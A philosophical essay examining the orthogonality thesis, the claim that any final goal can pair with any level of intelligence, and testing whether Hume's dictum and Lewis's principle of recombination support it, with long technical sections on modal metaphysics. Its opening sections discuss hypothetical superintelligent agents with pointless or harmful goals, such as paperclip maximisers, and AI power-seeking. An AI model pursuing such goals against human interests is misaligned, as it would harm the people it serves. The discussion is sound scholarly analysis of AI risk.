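# Lewis's principle of recombination and whether any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence

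## The claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and ultimate aims are independent across possible agents, so a brilliant agent could want something cruel or merely pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, and a position along one does not determine the position along the other. Each point on Bostrom's graph represents a "logically possible artificial agent". He claimed that, in principle, agents at almost every level of intelligence could have "more or less any" final goal. The tentative wording allows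 for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system whose memory could not hold a very complicated goal.

Bostrom's examples are deliberately odd. He thinks one can easily conceive of an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe it can reach. An evolved alien might well care about food, injury and its offspring, as evolved creatures typically do, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

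The modal core of the thesis, the part about what could be the case, can be called free pairing. It is the claim that no level of intelligence requires or excludes any particular final goal, apart from stated exceptions. A level of intelligence could exclude some goals without requiring any particular one. Suppose that highly intelligent agents could love truth or love beauty but could have no other final goal. High intelligence would then require neither love, since an agent might have the other one instead, but it would exclude counting sand as a final goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis modestly, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. This version concerns only whether intelligence requires a particular goal, whereas Bostrom's wording also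 concerns whether it excludes one.

A general philosophical principle seems to support this claim. In the eighteenth century, David Hume held that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences. In the twentieth, David Lewis developed this idea into a principle of recombination, according to which anything can coexist with anything else and can also fail to coexist with it. If a final goal and a level of intelligence are distinct in the relevant sense, it seems to follow that they can be paired freely. Whether they are distinct in that sense is a harder question than the picture of two axes suggests.

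### What counts as intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out how to reach ends one already has. He also describes it as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, which makes it natural to put intelligence and motivation on separate axes.

Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers hold that being rational requires having sound goals. He uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares in the normal way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a position on that and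 doesn't need to, because the man could still be superb at prediction and planning. He argues similarly that even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, an agent might reason perfectly about means while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand those facts.

Armstrong, who defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, assumes even less about what intelligence is. He prefers the term "efficiency" and asks only whether an agent can achieve its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. Such minimal definitions keep critics from winning the argument by including good values in the meaning of "intelligent". But they don't settle the argument in Bostrom's favour, because they leave open whether high levels of this capacity are compatible with every goal.

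### Senses of "could"

People use "cannot" for different kinds of obstacles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives these examples. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Philosophers sort such cases using possible worlds, which are maximally specific ways the world could have been. There is a possible world in which you got up later today, and another in which life never developed on Earth.

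*The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner 2007), an encyclopedia entry revised in 2021, gives the standard definitions of the three kinds of possibility that matter here. A proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Metaphysical possibility is more controversial. On the traditional account, a proposition is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world. Under that account, the natures of things limit which worlds are possible, but the laws of nature do not. On the usual picture, whatever is physically possible is metaphysically possible, and whatever is metaphysically possible is logically possible, but the reverse does not hold.

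Gold with atomic number 78, for example, breaks no law of logic, and before chemists studied gold, nobody could have ruled it out by reasoning alone. But if having atomic number 79 is essential to being gold, then a substance with atomic number 78 is not gold, however much it looks like it, and no possible world contains gold with atomic number 78.

Like that gold, a brilliant paperclip maximiser could turn out to be impossible, even though we can describe it without contradiction and, as Bostrom rightly says, easily conceive of it. Something in the nature of high intelligence might rule it out without our having noticed. So calling each point on the graph "logically possible", in the strict sense, is a weak claim. Free pairing is more interesting as a claim about metaphysical possibility, which is also the kind of possibility that Lewis's principle concerns.

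Some philosophers reject the usual distinction between logical, metaphysical and physical possibility. Mallozzi and colleagues report that David Chalmers takes metaphysical and logical possibility to coincide. If he is right, Bostrom's wording already makes the metaphysical claim. Sydney Shoemaker equates metaphysical possibility with physical possibility, so on his view, whether some world contains a paperclip maximiser depends on what the laws of nature allow.

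Armstrong argues that, for more or less any goal, a superintelligent agent with that goal could physically exist in our universe. He treats whether humans could build such agents as a further question. His thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether an agent could move freely from one combination to another. He thinks low intelligence needs no separate argument, since one can always make an agent less intelligent.

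### Possible, likely and easy

Knowing that an agent could exist tells us little about whether one will. Bostrom makes part of this point in a footnote. He says that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he says that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. This is a claim about engineering, and the thesis gives it no support.

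*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, distinguishes three claims that its author had heard people confuse. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is theoretically possible. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of an unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation are almost entirely statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an agent is would tell you almost nothing about what it wants. The word "orthogonal" encourages this last reading, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll by the post's author, 14 of 16 respondents thought the orthogonality thesis implied no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 picked answers about theoretical possibility. The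 polls are too small and too sensitive to wording to show how common the confusion is, but they do suggest that it exists.

One commenter on the post borrowed a comparison from Ben Garfinkel: cars could in principle have any goals, but this has almost no bearing on what goals they will have. The same is true of recombination. A principle about what can coexist with what might support the claim that a combination is theoretically possible, but it could never show that the combination is probable, because it does not weight the possibilities. Nor could it show that the combination is easy to produce. *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the reference site Arbital, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, on which at least one possible agent pursues a given tractable goal, from a strong form, on which such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. A principle of recombination could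 support only the weak form.

People who agree that any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence can therefore still disagree about which pairings are likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) concedes that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, but argues that competition, training and self-modification would favour agents that want more intelligence for its own sake over agents with small fixed goals. If that is right, highly intelligent agents with small fixed goals will be rare or short-lived, which is consistent with the claim that intelligence and goals can vary freely.

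The same commenter thought the claim of possibility almost trivial and doubted that anyone had ever denied it, but some people have come close. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies to views on which a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals, and Armstrong cites work that starts from Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent is obliged to respect the freedom and well-being of every other. A necessary link between intelligence and even one goal would refute free pairing, regardless of how improbable paperclip maximisers are.

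### Two theses of Hume

When Bostrom mentions Hume in support of his thesis, he is referring to Hume's theory of motivation. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argues that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He considers two kinds of reasoning. The first deals with abstract relations, as in mathematics, and doesn't move anyone to act by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The second traces causes and effects, but we don't care that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. On Hume's account, the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it.

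Bostrom uses Hume's theory that beliefs never motivate on their own to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent must arrive at certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these must produce certain motives. If Hume is right, the beliefs need not produce those motives. Bostrom adds that his thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory, and he offers other arguments for readers who reject it.

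In the same section of the *Treatise*, Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. This sounds like free pairing, but his argument doesn't address which minds could have which passions. He argues that a passion is an "original existence", meaning that it is not a copy of anything. Anger no more represents some other object than thirst or height does. Only copies can be true or false, because only they can agree or disagree with what they represent, so a passion cannot be false and reason cannot contradict it. Being an original also doesn't make a thing able to exist apart from others. For example, a dent in a car door is not a copy of anything, but it cannot exist without the door.

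Separability comes from Hume's discussion of causes. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume says that no object implies the existence of any other if we consider the objects in themselves. If flame implied heat, we could not conceive of one without the other. But we always can, because distinct ideas are separable, and Hume holds that a clear idea of a thing proves that the thing is possible. (The example of gold gives reason to be cautious about that last step.) We learn only from experience that flame and heat go together.

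Hume extends this idea to the mind in the *Appendix* to the *Treatise*. He holds that all our perceptions, which for him include love and hatred as well as thought and sensation, are distinct from one another and may exist separately. He adds that the mind never perceives any "real connexion" among distinct existences, which *Hume's Appendix Problem and Associative Connections* explains as a metaphysically necessary connection. This still allows a looser kind of dependence. Hume thought that perceptions in fact depend on the brain but denied that they must. The modern version of this doctrine, the claim that no metaphysically necessary connections hold between distinct entities, is called Hume's dictum.

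The claim that every action needs a desire does not establish that any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence. Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008) helps to show why by separating this claim from a second part of the Humean theory, that reasoning can change an agent's desires only if some desire is already among the premises. Michael Smith accepts the first claim and denies the second. On his view, an agent can acquire a new desire by reasoning from beliefs about what it would want if it were fully rational. A good enough reasoner might then reason its way to a particular final goal, whatever it had wanted before.

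Even with the second claim added, free pairing does not follow. Suppose every mind able to plan above a certain level also wanted to understand its surroundings as an end in itself. Suppose too that this desire came with the ability rather than from reasoning, and that no mind could have the ability without it. Such a mind would still act as Hume requires, moved by desire and guided by belief, and its reasoning would never produce a desire from beliefs alone. But free pairing would be false, because no mind at that level could care only about sand.

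Hume's dictum would rule out this case, provided that the ability to plan and the desire to understand are distinct existences. Hume's own argument does not establish this premise, because it separates particular episodes of feeling and thinking, whereas a level of intelligence is a standing capacity and a final goal may last as long as the agent does. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and goals are separate. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If this dependence is only a fact about how organisms came to be as they are, the premise could still be true, just as Hume's doctrine could still be true even though perceptions depend on brains. But if caring about something is part of what it is to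 learn or plan at all, then goals and capacities are not distinct, and Hume's dictum does not apply to them.

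## Lewis's principle of recombination and its limits

Hume's dictum rules out necessary connections between distinct things, but it does not specify which possibilities there are. David Lewis needed to specify them because of his view of possible worlds, known as modal realism. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he argued that each possible world is a whole universe, as concrete as ours, with no spatial, temporal or causal relation to any other. Lewis used these worlds to analyse possibility. He held that blue swans are possible because some world contains a blue swan, as real as the swans in ours. Bricker, in *David Lewis*, a guide to the book, points out that this analysis works only if there are enough worlds. Otherwise, some things that could have happened would happen in no world, and Lewis would have to call them impossible.

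Lewis wanted a guarantee that there are "no gaps in logical space", the whole range of possible worlds. He could not get this by requiring that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, because he identified the ways a world could be with the worlds themselves. As Peter van Inwagen had pointed out, the requirement then means only that every world is identical to some world. *Plenitude and Recombination* (Wilson 2021) quotes Lewis's remark that this would be true if there were only seventeen worlds, or one, or none.

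Lewis proposed the principle of recombination. It holds, roughly, that "anything can coexist with anything else", as long as the two things have different positions in space and time, and that anything can also fail to coexist with anything else. Lewis gave an example of each claim. Logical space would have a gap if dragons and unicorns were each possible but no dragon could stand next to a unicorn. It would also have a gap if a talking head could exist joined to a human body but not apart from one. The condition about positions matters for minds because an agent's intelligence and goals do not obviously occupy different positions.

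### Duplicates and natural properties

Taken literally, the claim about coexistence is false on Lewis's own view. Worlds do not overlap, so a dragon in one world cannot also exist in another world alongside a unicorn. Lewis also wanted to state the principle without words such as "can", since he was using worlds to explain their meaning. He solved both problems by stating the principle in terms of duplicates. A duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, which are the properties it has because of how it is in itself, regardless of its surroundings.

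Restated this way, the principle contains no modal vocabulary. Any part of one world and any part of another have duplicates that exist together in some world. Any two distinct parts of a single world also have duplicates that exist without each other, where "distinct" means roughly that the parts do not overlap.

Suppose that one world contains a dragon and another contains a unicorn. By the principle, some world contains a duplicate of each, side by side, because the duplicates can stand in any arrangement that their sizes and shapes allow. The talking head example starts from the actual world, where a speaker's head does not overlap the rest of the speaker's body. By the principle, some world contains a duplicate of the head but no duplicate of the rest of the body. Actual heads need lungs and a blood supply to talk, but only because of the laws of nature, which Lewis thought differ from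 world to world.

Lewis defined duplicates by distinguishing properties that make for real resemblance from those that do not. My left shoe and the planet Neptune share the property of being either a shoe or a planet, but this does not make them alike. Lewis held that a small stock of properties and relations, which he called perfectly natural, accounts for all the real similarities and differences among things. Physics gives us our best candidates, such as mass, charge and distance. Two things are duplicates if they have the same perfectly natural properties and if we can pair off their parts so that paired parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations to one another. The definition includes relations because the arrangement of a thing's parts seems to be intrinsic to it, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes on his blog. If a molecule's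 atoms were put together in a different order, the result would not be a duplicate of the molecule.

Duplicates need not share their origins or anything that depends on their surroundings. A duplicate of a banknote in a world without people would have the same paper and ink, but it would not be money. Many philosophers think that a person could not have had different parents, which looks like a necessary connection between distinct things. *Recombination And Intrinsicality* explains that Lewis's principle is consistent with such connections because a duplicate of you need not be you. A duplicate of you could exist in a world without duplicates of your parents, even if you could not exist without your parents. Lewis's principle is in this respect weaker than the slogan that anything can exist without anything else, because it implies only that something with the same intrinsic properties could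 do so.

### Why the exact wording is hard

Lewis wanted the principle to cover more than pairs and single copies. If the Mona Lisa could exist, there could presumably be three paintings just like it. Schwarz, in *A better Principle of Recombination?*, reports Lewis as suggesting, roughly, that for any parts of worlds and any number of duplicates of each, there is a world that contains those duplicates and nothing else, as long as some possible spacetime has room for them. Almost every phrase in this formulation has caused difficulty.

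The phrase "any number of duplicates" could mean exactly that number or at least that number. Schwarz shows in a later post, *The Principle of Recombination for Individuals*, that neither reading works. No world could contain exactly three duplicates of Berlin and exactly two of Kreuzberg, a district of Berlin, because each duplicate of Berlin contains a duplicate of Kreuzberg, which already makes three. A world could contain at least three and at least two, but on this reading the principle is too weak, because it never guarantees a world without duplicates of a given thing. It would be true even if everything had a duplicate in every world, in which case nothing could exist without a duplicate of everything else.

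The words "and nothing else" were meant to ensure that things can be left out of a world. Daniel Nolan, whose paper on recombination is the source of much of this debate, wanted to drop them. If a thing B consists of two duplicates of A, he pointed out, no world could contain one B, one A and nothing else. Schwarz at first replied that we should keep the words and apply the principle only to distinct things, which would exclude a thing and its own part. He also proposed dropping "any number of", since we can get many Mona Lisas without it. If many worlds each contain a duplicate of the Mona Lisa, those duplicates are distinct things, and the principle implies that some world contains duplicates of them all.

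In the later post Schwarz preferred a version that uses a list on which the same item may appear more than once. If the list contains Berlin three times, New York twice and Kreuzberg once, then some world divides completely into six non-overlapping parts, one duplicate for each entry. That world contains four Kreuzbergs, three of them inside Berlins, but nobody has to specify that number in advance. Schwarz thought this version tolerable, though he found it odd that such an intuitive idea should need such a complicated statement.

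Efird and Stoneham argued in *What is the principle of recombination?* that a precise principle needs no restrictions. They kept the exact numbers and avoided the Kreuzberg problem by considering only "intrinsically distinct" things, which means roughly that no part of one is a duplicate of any part of the other. Bricker objects in his *Postscript to “Principles of Plenitude”* (2016) that this leaves out cases to which Hume's dictum should apply. Two perfectly matching coins are still separate, so a principle that expresses the dictum ought to cover them as a pair. Efird and Stoneham can obtain a world with two such coins by asking for two duplicates of one coin, but their principle does not apply to the coins together.

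Bricker also found a case in which the exact numbers still lead to an impossible world. The case is a history that has a first epoch and repeats it forever. Removing the first epoch leaves a perfect duplicate of the whole history, and so does removing the first two. Any world that contains one duplicate of this history therefore contains infinitely many, so no world can contain exactly one.

George Darby and Duncan Watson criticised Efird and Stoneham on different grounds. Their objection concerned gunk, which is matter that divides into smaller and smaller parts forever. They thought that a good principle of recombination, applied to a world of gunk, should lead to a world without any, and they complained that Efird and Stoneham's principle doesn't. Their own version drops the exact numbers and requires that the chosen duplicates together make up a whole world. Bricker thinks this wording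 is an improvement but the complaint is mistaken. Every part of a piece of gunk is also gunk, so cutting it up and pasting the pieces together gives more gunk, and this is true under Darby and Watson's principle too.

Bricker's own formulation uses arrangements. An arrangement assigns each of the chosen things to one or more places of the right size and shape in some possible spacetime, and the places must not overlap. For any such arrangement, Bricker's principle requires a world where duplicates of the things occupy their assigned places. To get three Berlins, we assign Berlin to three places. Schwarz, Darby and Watson, and Bricker all avoid the counting problem in much the same way: they specify what goes into a world, and this determines the number of duplicates. This is good evidence that the problem came from the wording of the principle rather than the idea behind it.

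It is less clear how much is implied by the claim that anything can fail to coexist with anything else. If two coins are perfect duplicates, every world with a duplicate of one contains a duplicate of the other, because the same coin duplicates both. We can ask only for a world with no more such coins than the first one requires. The claim also doesn't imply that a thing could exist entirely alone, or that it could fail to exist at all. Lewis came to think that anything could exist alone, and counted this as part of an attractive combinatorial view of possibility. Bricker disagrees, because if your body made up a whole world, space and time would have to be exactly the size and shape of your body's path through them. He thinks recombination should not decide whether such a small, bounded spacetime is possible. Recombination also doesn't guarantee that a thing could fail to exist. If every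 world we started from consisted of duplicates of a single kind of atom, cutting and pasting would never produce a world without that kind of atom.

### Describing the worlds and generating them

Wilson distinguishes two roles that Lewis's principle might play. In its independence role, the principle expresses the denial of necessary connections, and for this it need only be true of whatever worlds there are. In its generative role, it specifies which further worlds there must be, given some things to start from, so it needs a rich supply of those things.

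Lewis conceded that recombination "falls short of capturing all the plenitude of possibilities". There could have been fundamental properties that nothing in the actual world has, such as a basic feature of particles quite unlike mass or charge. Lewis called these alien properties, and rearranging things that lack them cannot produce them. In letters that Wilson quotes, Lewis accepted that there is a world with a five-dimensional spacetime but did not want recombination alone to imply this. In them he also considered the possibility that some quantity has a value in one world that never appears in another, like a missing shade of blue. Bricker concludes that a full account of which worlds there are needs two further principles, one about the structures that space and time could have and one about the basic properties that things could have.

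One can read these concessions as harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Problems for Concretism* argues that people who complain about alien properties have misunderstood what the principle is for. On this reading, Lewis assumed that there are worlds for all the possibilities and used recombination to express how rich they are, not as an axiom from which to derive them. Wilson's evidence that Lewis kept looking for further principles to fill the gaps counts against this reading. But whatever Lewis intended, anyone who uses recombination to argue that some unfamiliar thing is possible is using it to derive possibilities, and has to say what is being recombined.

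What recombination makes possible depends heavily on which materials we recombine. In his *Critical Notice* (1992) of a book by David Armstrong (not the Armstrong of *General Purpose Intelligence*), Lewis considered recombining only particles and things built out of them. We could then put an emu's head and neck on a kangaroo's body, but we couldn't put an electron's mass together with a quark's charge, since neither is a part that we can cut out and paste elsewhere. David Armstrong thought that even the smallest particles are like layer cakes, with one layer for mass, another for charge and so on. If he was right, recombination makes new kinds of particle possible, because we can take the layers apart. Lewis added that these particles might be possible even if Armstrong was wrong, but not because of recombination.

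Russell and Hawthorne make the same point with marbles in *Possible Patterns* (2017). If there could be a red marble and there could be a square marble, Lewis's principle about duplicates implies that some world contains both, but it doesn't imply that any marble could be both red and square. In a late paper, published in 2009, Lewis extended the principle to what he called abstract parts, meaning fundamental properties, so that they too could be rearranged. This is a considerable extension, but it covers only fundamental properties. Redness is probably not one of them, and it would take further argument to show that a final goal or an ability to plan is.

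The principle is also difficult to apply to ordinary objects. It is presumably behind our belief that pigs could fly, but Bricker notes that a flying pig would require recombining genes, or even atoms, rather than just sticking wings on a pig. We would then need to know that certain arrangements of genes or atoms are enough to make something a pig. Bricker finds this awkward, because most people are sure that flying pigs are possible without having any view about what makes something a pig. His worry suggests that we can be surer that something is possible than that its possibility follows from recombination.

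### The Forrest–Armstrong argument

So far the trouble has been that the principle gives us too little. In 1984 Peter Forrest and David Armstrong argued that it gives too much. They assumed that Lewis allowed any possible things to coexist, however many there were, and derived a contradiction. Lewis agreed that there was a contradiction but said that he had never accepted the unrestricted principle. Bricker (2018), in *All Worlds in One*, sets out Lewis's version of the argument in fourteen steps, which reduce to these:

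1. Suppose that, for any possible things whatever, some world contains duplicates of all of them, with no overlap between the duplicates.
2. Worlds are themselves possible things.
3. So some world contains separate duplicates of all the worlds. Call it the big world.
4. Let K be the number of electrons in the big world, where K is greater than 1.
5. There are 2^K − 1 ways to select one or more of these electrons.
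6. For each selection, there is a world rather like the big world in which only the selected electrons remain.
7. So there are at least 2^K − 1 of these reduced worlds, and each contains at least one electron.
8. The big world contains a separate duplicate of every reduced world, so it contains at least 2^K − 1 electrons.
9. But 2^K − 1 is greater than K. The big world therefore contains more electrons than it contains, which is impossible, and the supposition in step 1 is false.

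The number in step 5 comes from the fact that each electron is either in the selection or out of it. This gives 2^K selections, and we subtract the one that leaves every electron out. With three electrons, for example, there are seven selections. If K is infinite, Cantor's theorem ensures that 2^K is still larger than K. It isn't a contradiction by itself that the big world contains a duplicate of itself as a smaller part, since the endlessly repeating history does that too. The contradiction comes only from the count of electrons. (To avoid a dispute about whether being an electron is intrinsic, Bricker counts objects without parts instead.)

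Nolan found a gap between steps 6 and 7. Suppose the big world contained three electrons, perfectly alike and equally far apart. There are three ways to keep only one of them, but the results would match in every respect, so one world with one electron can serve for all three. Likewise, one world with two electrons can serve for all three ways of keeping two. Including the one way of keeping all three, the seven selections require only three worlds, which is no more than the number of electrons. In general, K perfectly similar electrons require at most K reduced worlds, so the contradiction disappears.

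The original argument does succeed against a haecceitist, someone who thinks that two possibilities can differ only in which individual is which. To a haecceitist, a world in which only the first electron remains is different from a world in which only the second does, even if nobody could tell the two worlds apart. Lewis was not a haecceitist, and he stated his principle in terms of duplicates, so it is puzzling that he thought the argument was sound.

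Bricker suggests that Lewis was relying on the idea that the reduced worlds are "rather like" the big world. If the remaining electrons have to keep their places, then selections of the same size will usually leave different patterns behind, and different patterns require different worlds. This helps, but the argument is still incomplete because it doesn't rule out worlds in which every object is equally far from every other. In such a world, all selections of a given size would leave the same pattern.

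Bricker closes it by adding assumptions about how varied the worlds are. One is that, for any structure a world could have, some world has that structure and no two of its parts are duplicates. Some world then has the same structure as the big world, but its smallest objects all differ from one another. Every selection of these objects leaves a different collection of kinds, so the 2^K − 1 reduced worlds are all different.

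Another repair relies only on the structure of time, not on unfamiliar kinds of object. Suppose that time could consist of any finite number of separate instants. Bricker thinks it would be arbitrary to allow only finite numbers, so he lets the instants be ordered like any ordinal. The ordinals are the standard extension of the counting numbers into the infinite. For example, the instants might be ordered like the counting numbers, or like the counting numbers with one more instant after all of them. For any infinite number K, there are more than K such orderings with at most K instants. The big world would have to contain a separate duplicate of a world with each ordering, so again it would have to contain more things than it does.

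These repairs depend on their assumptions, and Lewis did not accept the strongest of Bricker's principles about variety. But the argument needs only weaker assumptions, and most people who like the idea that logical space has no gaps will find some of them hard to reject.

Russell and Hawthorne reach a similar result without assuming that worlds are concrete universes. They consider two ideas about what is possible. The pattern idea is that any pattern of basic properties and relations among things is possible. The cut-and-paste idea is that, for any worlds, there is a single world that contains a separate copy of each. Nolan showed that the two ideas are consistent for properties that things have individually, such as redness. The pattern of redness among infinitely many marbles depends only on how many are red and how many are not. If each of these numbers is finite or the smallest infinite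 number, there are no more such patterns than there are counting numbers, and a single infinite world has room for a separate copy of each.

Relations are different. Suppose that marbles can "zap" one another and are lined up like the counting numbers, and that each marble zaps itself and every marble after it. Which other marbles it zaps then determines its place in the line. Now suppose that some of the marbles stop zapping themselves. Because no two marbles have the same place, each choice of which marbles stop gives a different pattern, so there are more patterns than marbles. A world with separate copies of all the patterns would have to contain more marbles than it contains.

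Russell and Hawthorne show that the contradiction goes away if the copies need not be separate and may share marbles. A single infinite pattern of zapping can contain every pattern of the same size or smaller, if those patterns overlap. But Lewis wanted duplicates that don't overlap, and relations of distance and time hold each of his worlds together. So the consistency result for redness is not much help to someone who wants both ideas in full.

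### The size-and-shape proviso

Lewis responded to Forrest and Armstrong by restricting the principle. Things can be recombined, he wrote, "size and shape permitting", meaning that they have to fit into a spacetime of some possible size and shape. This blocks the argument at step 3, because no possible spacetime has room for duplicates of all the worlds. The restriction makes no difference for a dragon and a unicorn, or for anything else of ordinary size.

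Nolan and others have found the restriction ad hoc. The idea that distinct things have no necessary connections doesn't suggest a limit on how many of them can coexist, and the limit seems to be there only to prevent the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that it may exclude genuine possibilities. If there is a maximum number of objects that any spacetime can hold, then there could not be more things than that.

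Lewis's letter about five-dimensional spacetime suggests a better reason for the restriction. He thought that recombination should tell us how things can be arranged within a spacetime, not which spacetimes are possible. Without the proviso, the principle would imply that there are spacetimes large enough for any collection of things. Bricker accepts this reasoning and points out that his own version needs no separate proviso, because it applies only to arrangements within possible spacetimes. This makes the restriction less ad hoc, but it leaves open which spacetimes are possible, and an arbitrary answer would bring back the original complaint.

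In *Recombination unbound* (1996), Nolan recommends dropping the restriction and accepts that there are too many worlds to form a set. Sider gives the simplest form of the argument for this conclusion in *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents* (2009). Assume that, for any number, there could be that many things that are not sets. If there were a set of all such things across all the worlds, it would have some number of members, and there would be a larger number. By the assumption, some world contains at least that larger number of non-sets, so the set did not contain them all, and there can be no such set. Mathematicians say that things too numerous to form a set form a proper class.

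Giving up the set of all worlds would have caused a serious problem for Lewis's account of propositions. He identified a proposition with the set of worlds at which it is true, and a necessary proposition is true at every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that if there is no set of all worlds, there are no necessary propositions. Schwarz points out a similar problem for linguists and philosophers who treat the meaning of an expression as a function from worlds to sets of things. These problems make it inconvenient to hold that there is no set of all worlds, but they do not show that the view is false.

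A more serious objection is that denying that the worlds form a set doesn't save the unrestricted principle. Bricker restates the paradox using the plural phrase "the worlds", without claiming that they form a set. An unrestricted principle should still apply to all of them at once, and given his assumptions about variety, the big world would still be bigger than itself. Russell and Hawthorne show the same for their argument about zapping. They agree with Nolan that denying that certain sets exist can avoid the problem about ever larger numbers, but they find that it doesn't avoid the problem about relations. Nolan's criticism of the original argument was correct, but we must still reject the unrestricted principle if we accept enough variety among the worlds.

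Bricker therefore keeps the restriction and tries to give a principled account of which spacetimes are possible. In *Plenitude of Possible Structures* he starts with structures that have helped to explain something in our theories about the actual world, such as Euclidean space or the curved spaces that rivalled it. He then rules out arbitrary boundaries. If spaces with six and eight dimensions are possible, so are spaces with seven, because the mathematics that takes us from three dimensions to more has no natural place to skip or stop. But not every missing case is an arbitrary gap. There are regular solids with six faces and with eight but none with seven, because a regular solid with seven faces is a contradiction.

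Bricker concludes that there is no largest world. For every number, including the infinite ones, some world contains exactly that many smallest parts. This answers the objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia about excluded possibilities. But the contents of any one world form a set, and the worlds together do not, so no world has room for duplicates of all the worlds. Bricker agrees with Nolan that there is no set of worlds and with Lewis that recombination has limits. His account also depends on a general limit on the size of reality, and he admits that he does not know how to defend the truth of that assumption.

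Russell and Hawthorne derive nearly the same limit from the pattern idea alone. If every pattern among the members of a set is possible, and the things in any one world form a set, then for any set of worlds, some world contains separate copies of them all, but no world contains separate copies of all the worlds there are. The limit then follows from the nature of sets and the number of patterns, without any special rule about spacetime. That makes it much harder to dismiss Lewis's proviso as a device for avoiding one paradox, even if he never explained why the limit falls where it does.

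## What makes two things distinct existences

Lewis stated his principle for non-overlapping parts of worlds, such as a dragon and a unicorn. Philosophers apply Hume's dictum more widely, to events, properties and states of mind, where it is often unclear whether there are two separate things at all. The usual modern formulation, from Jessica Wilson (not the Wilson who wrote *Plenitude and Recombination*), is that there are no metaphysically necessary connections between "distinct, intrinsically typed, entities".

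The word "metaphysically" matters because a follower of Hume can agree that arsenic must kill, given the laws of nature. As Schwarz explains, Humeans typically deny that arsenic is deadly as a matter of metaphysical necessity.

Two things have a necessary connection if one requires the other, but also if they could not exist together. In *Half-Hearted Humeanism*, Segal (2015) puts the idea broadly: for any number of things, any way each could be in itself, and any arrangement in space and time, it is possible for the things to be those ways in that arrangement. When you strike a match and it lights, the same striking in the same oxygen could have led to nothing, or to a fire that burned down the house.

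The "entities" must be contingent, meaning they could have failed to exist. If numbers exist necessarily, you could not have existed without the number seven, but only because nothing could have existed without it. Bohn excludes such cases at the start in *From Hume's Dictum via Submergence to Composition as Identity or Mereological Nihilism*, and nobody seems to object.

### Intrinsic types

A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and a woman is a widow only if her spouse has died. Yet a sunburn is not the sun and a widow is not her late spouse, so each looks like a thing that cannot exist without another.

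Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, traces the necessity in the sunburn case to how the burn is described. The burn is a condition of someone's skin that could have existed without the sun. Barz gives a similar answer to Frank Jackson, who argued in 1973 that a husband is distinct from his wife although nobody can be a husband without having one. The sentence "Queen Elizabeth's husband could not have existed without her" is true if it means that no possible world contains someone married to Elizabeth but does not contain Elizabeth. It is false if it means that Prince Philip, the man she married, could not have existed if she had never been born, and only this false claim would contradict the dictum. Similarly, a woman who is a widow could have existed without her spouse, although she would not then have been a widow.

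This is why the dictum applies only to things that are intrinsically typed, or classified by what they are like in themselves. Without this restriction, it would be easy to refute because, as Segal points out, no world contains both a thing that coexists with a dinosaur and a thing that exists in a world without dinosaurs.

Barz applies the dictum to individuals, such as Philip himself, so he has to reject Saul Kripke's claim that nobody could have had different parents. Barz argues that the claim has absurd consequences. If Elizabeth could not have existed without George VI, nor he without George V, and so on back through her ancestors, then she could not have existed without certain primitive organisms at the beginning of evolution. That is surprising but hardly absurd, and someone who agrees with Kripke about parents can accept it. It is safer to state the dictum in terms of duplicates,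 as Segal and Lewis do, because it is then consistent with Kripke's claim.

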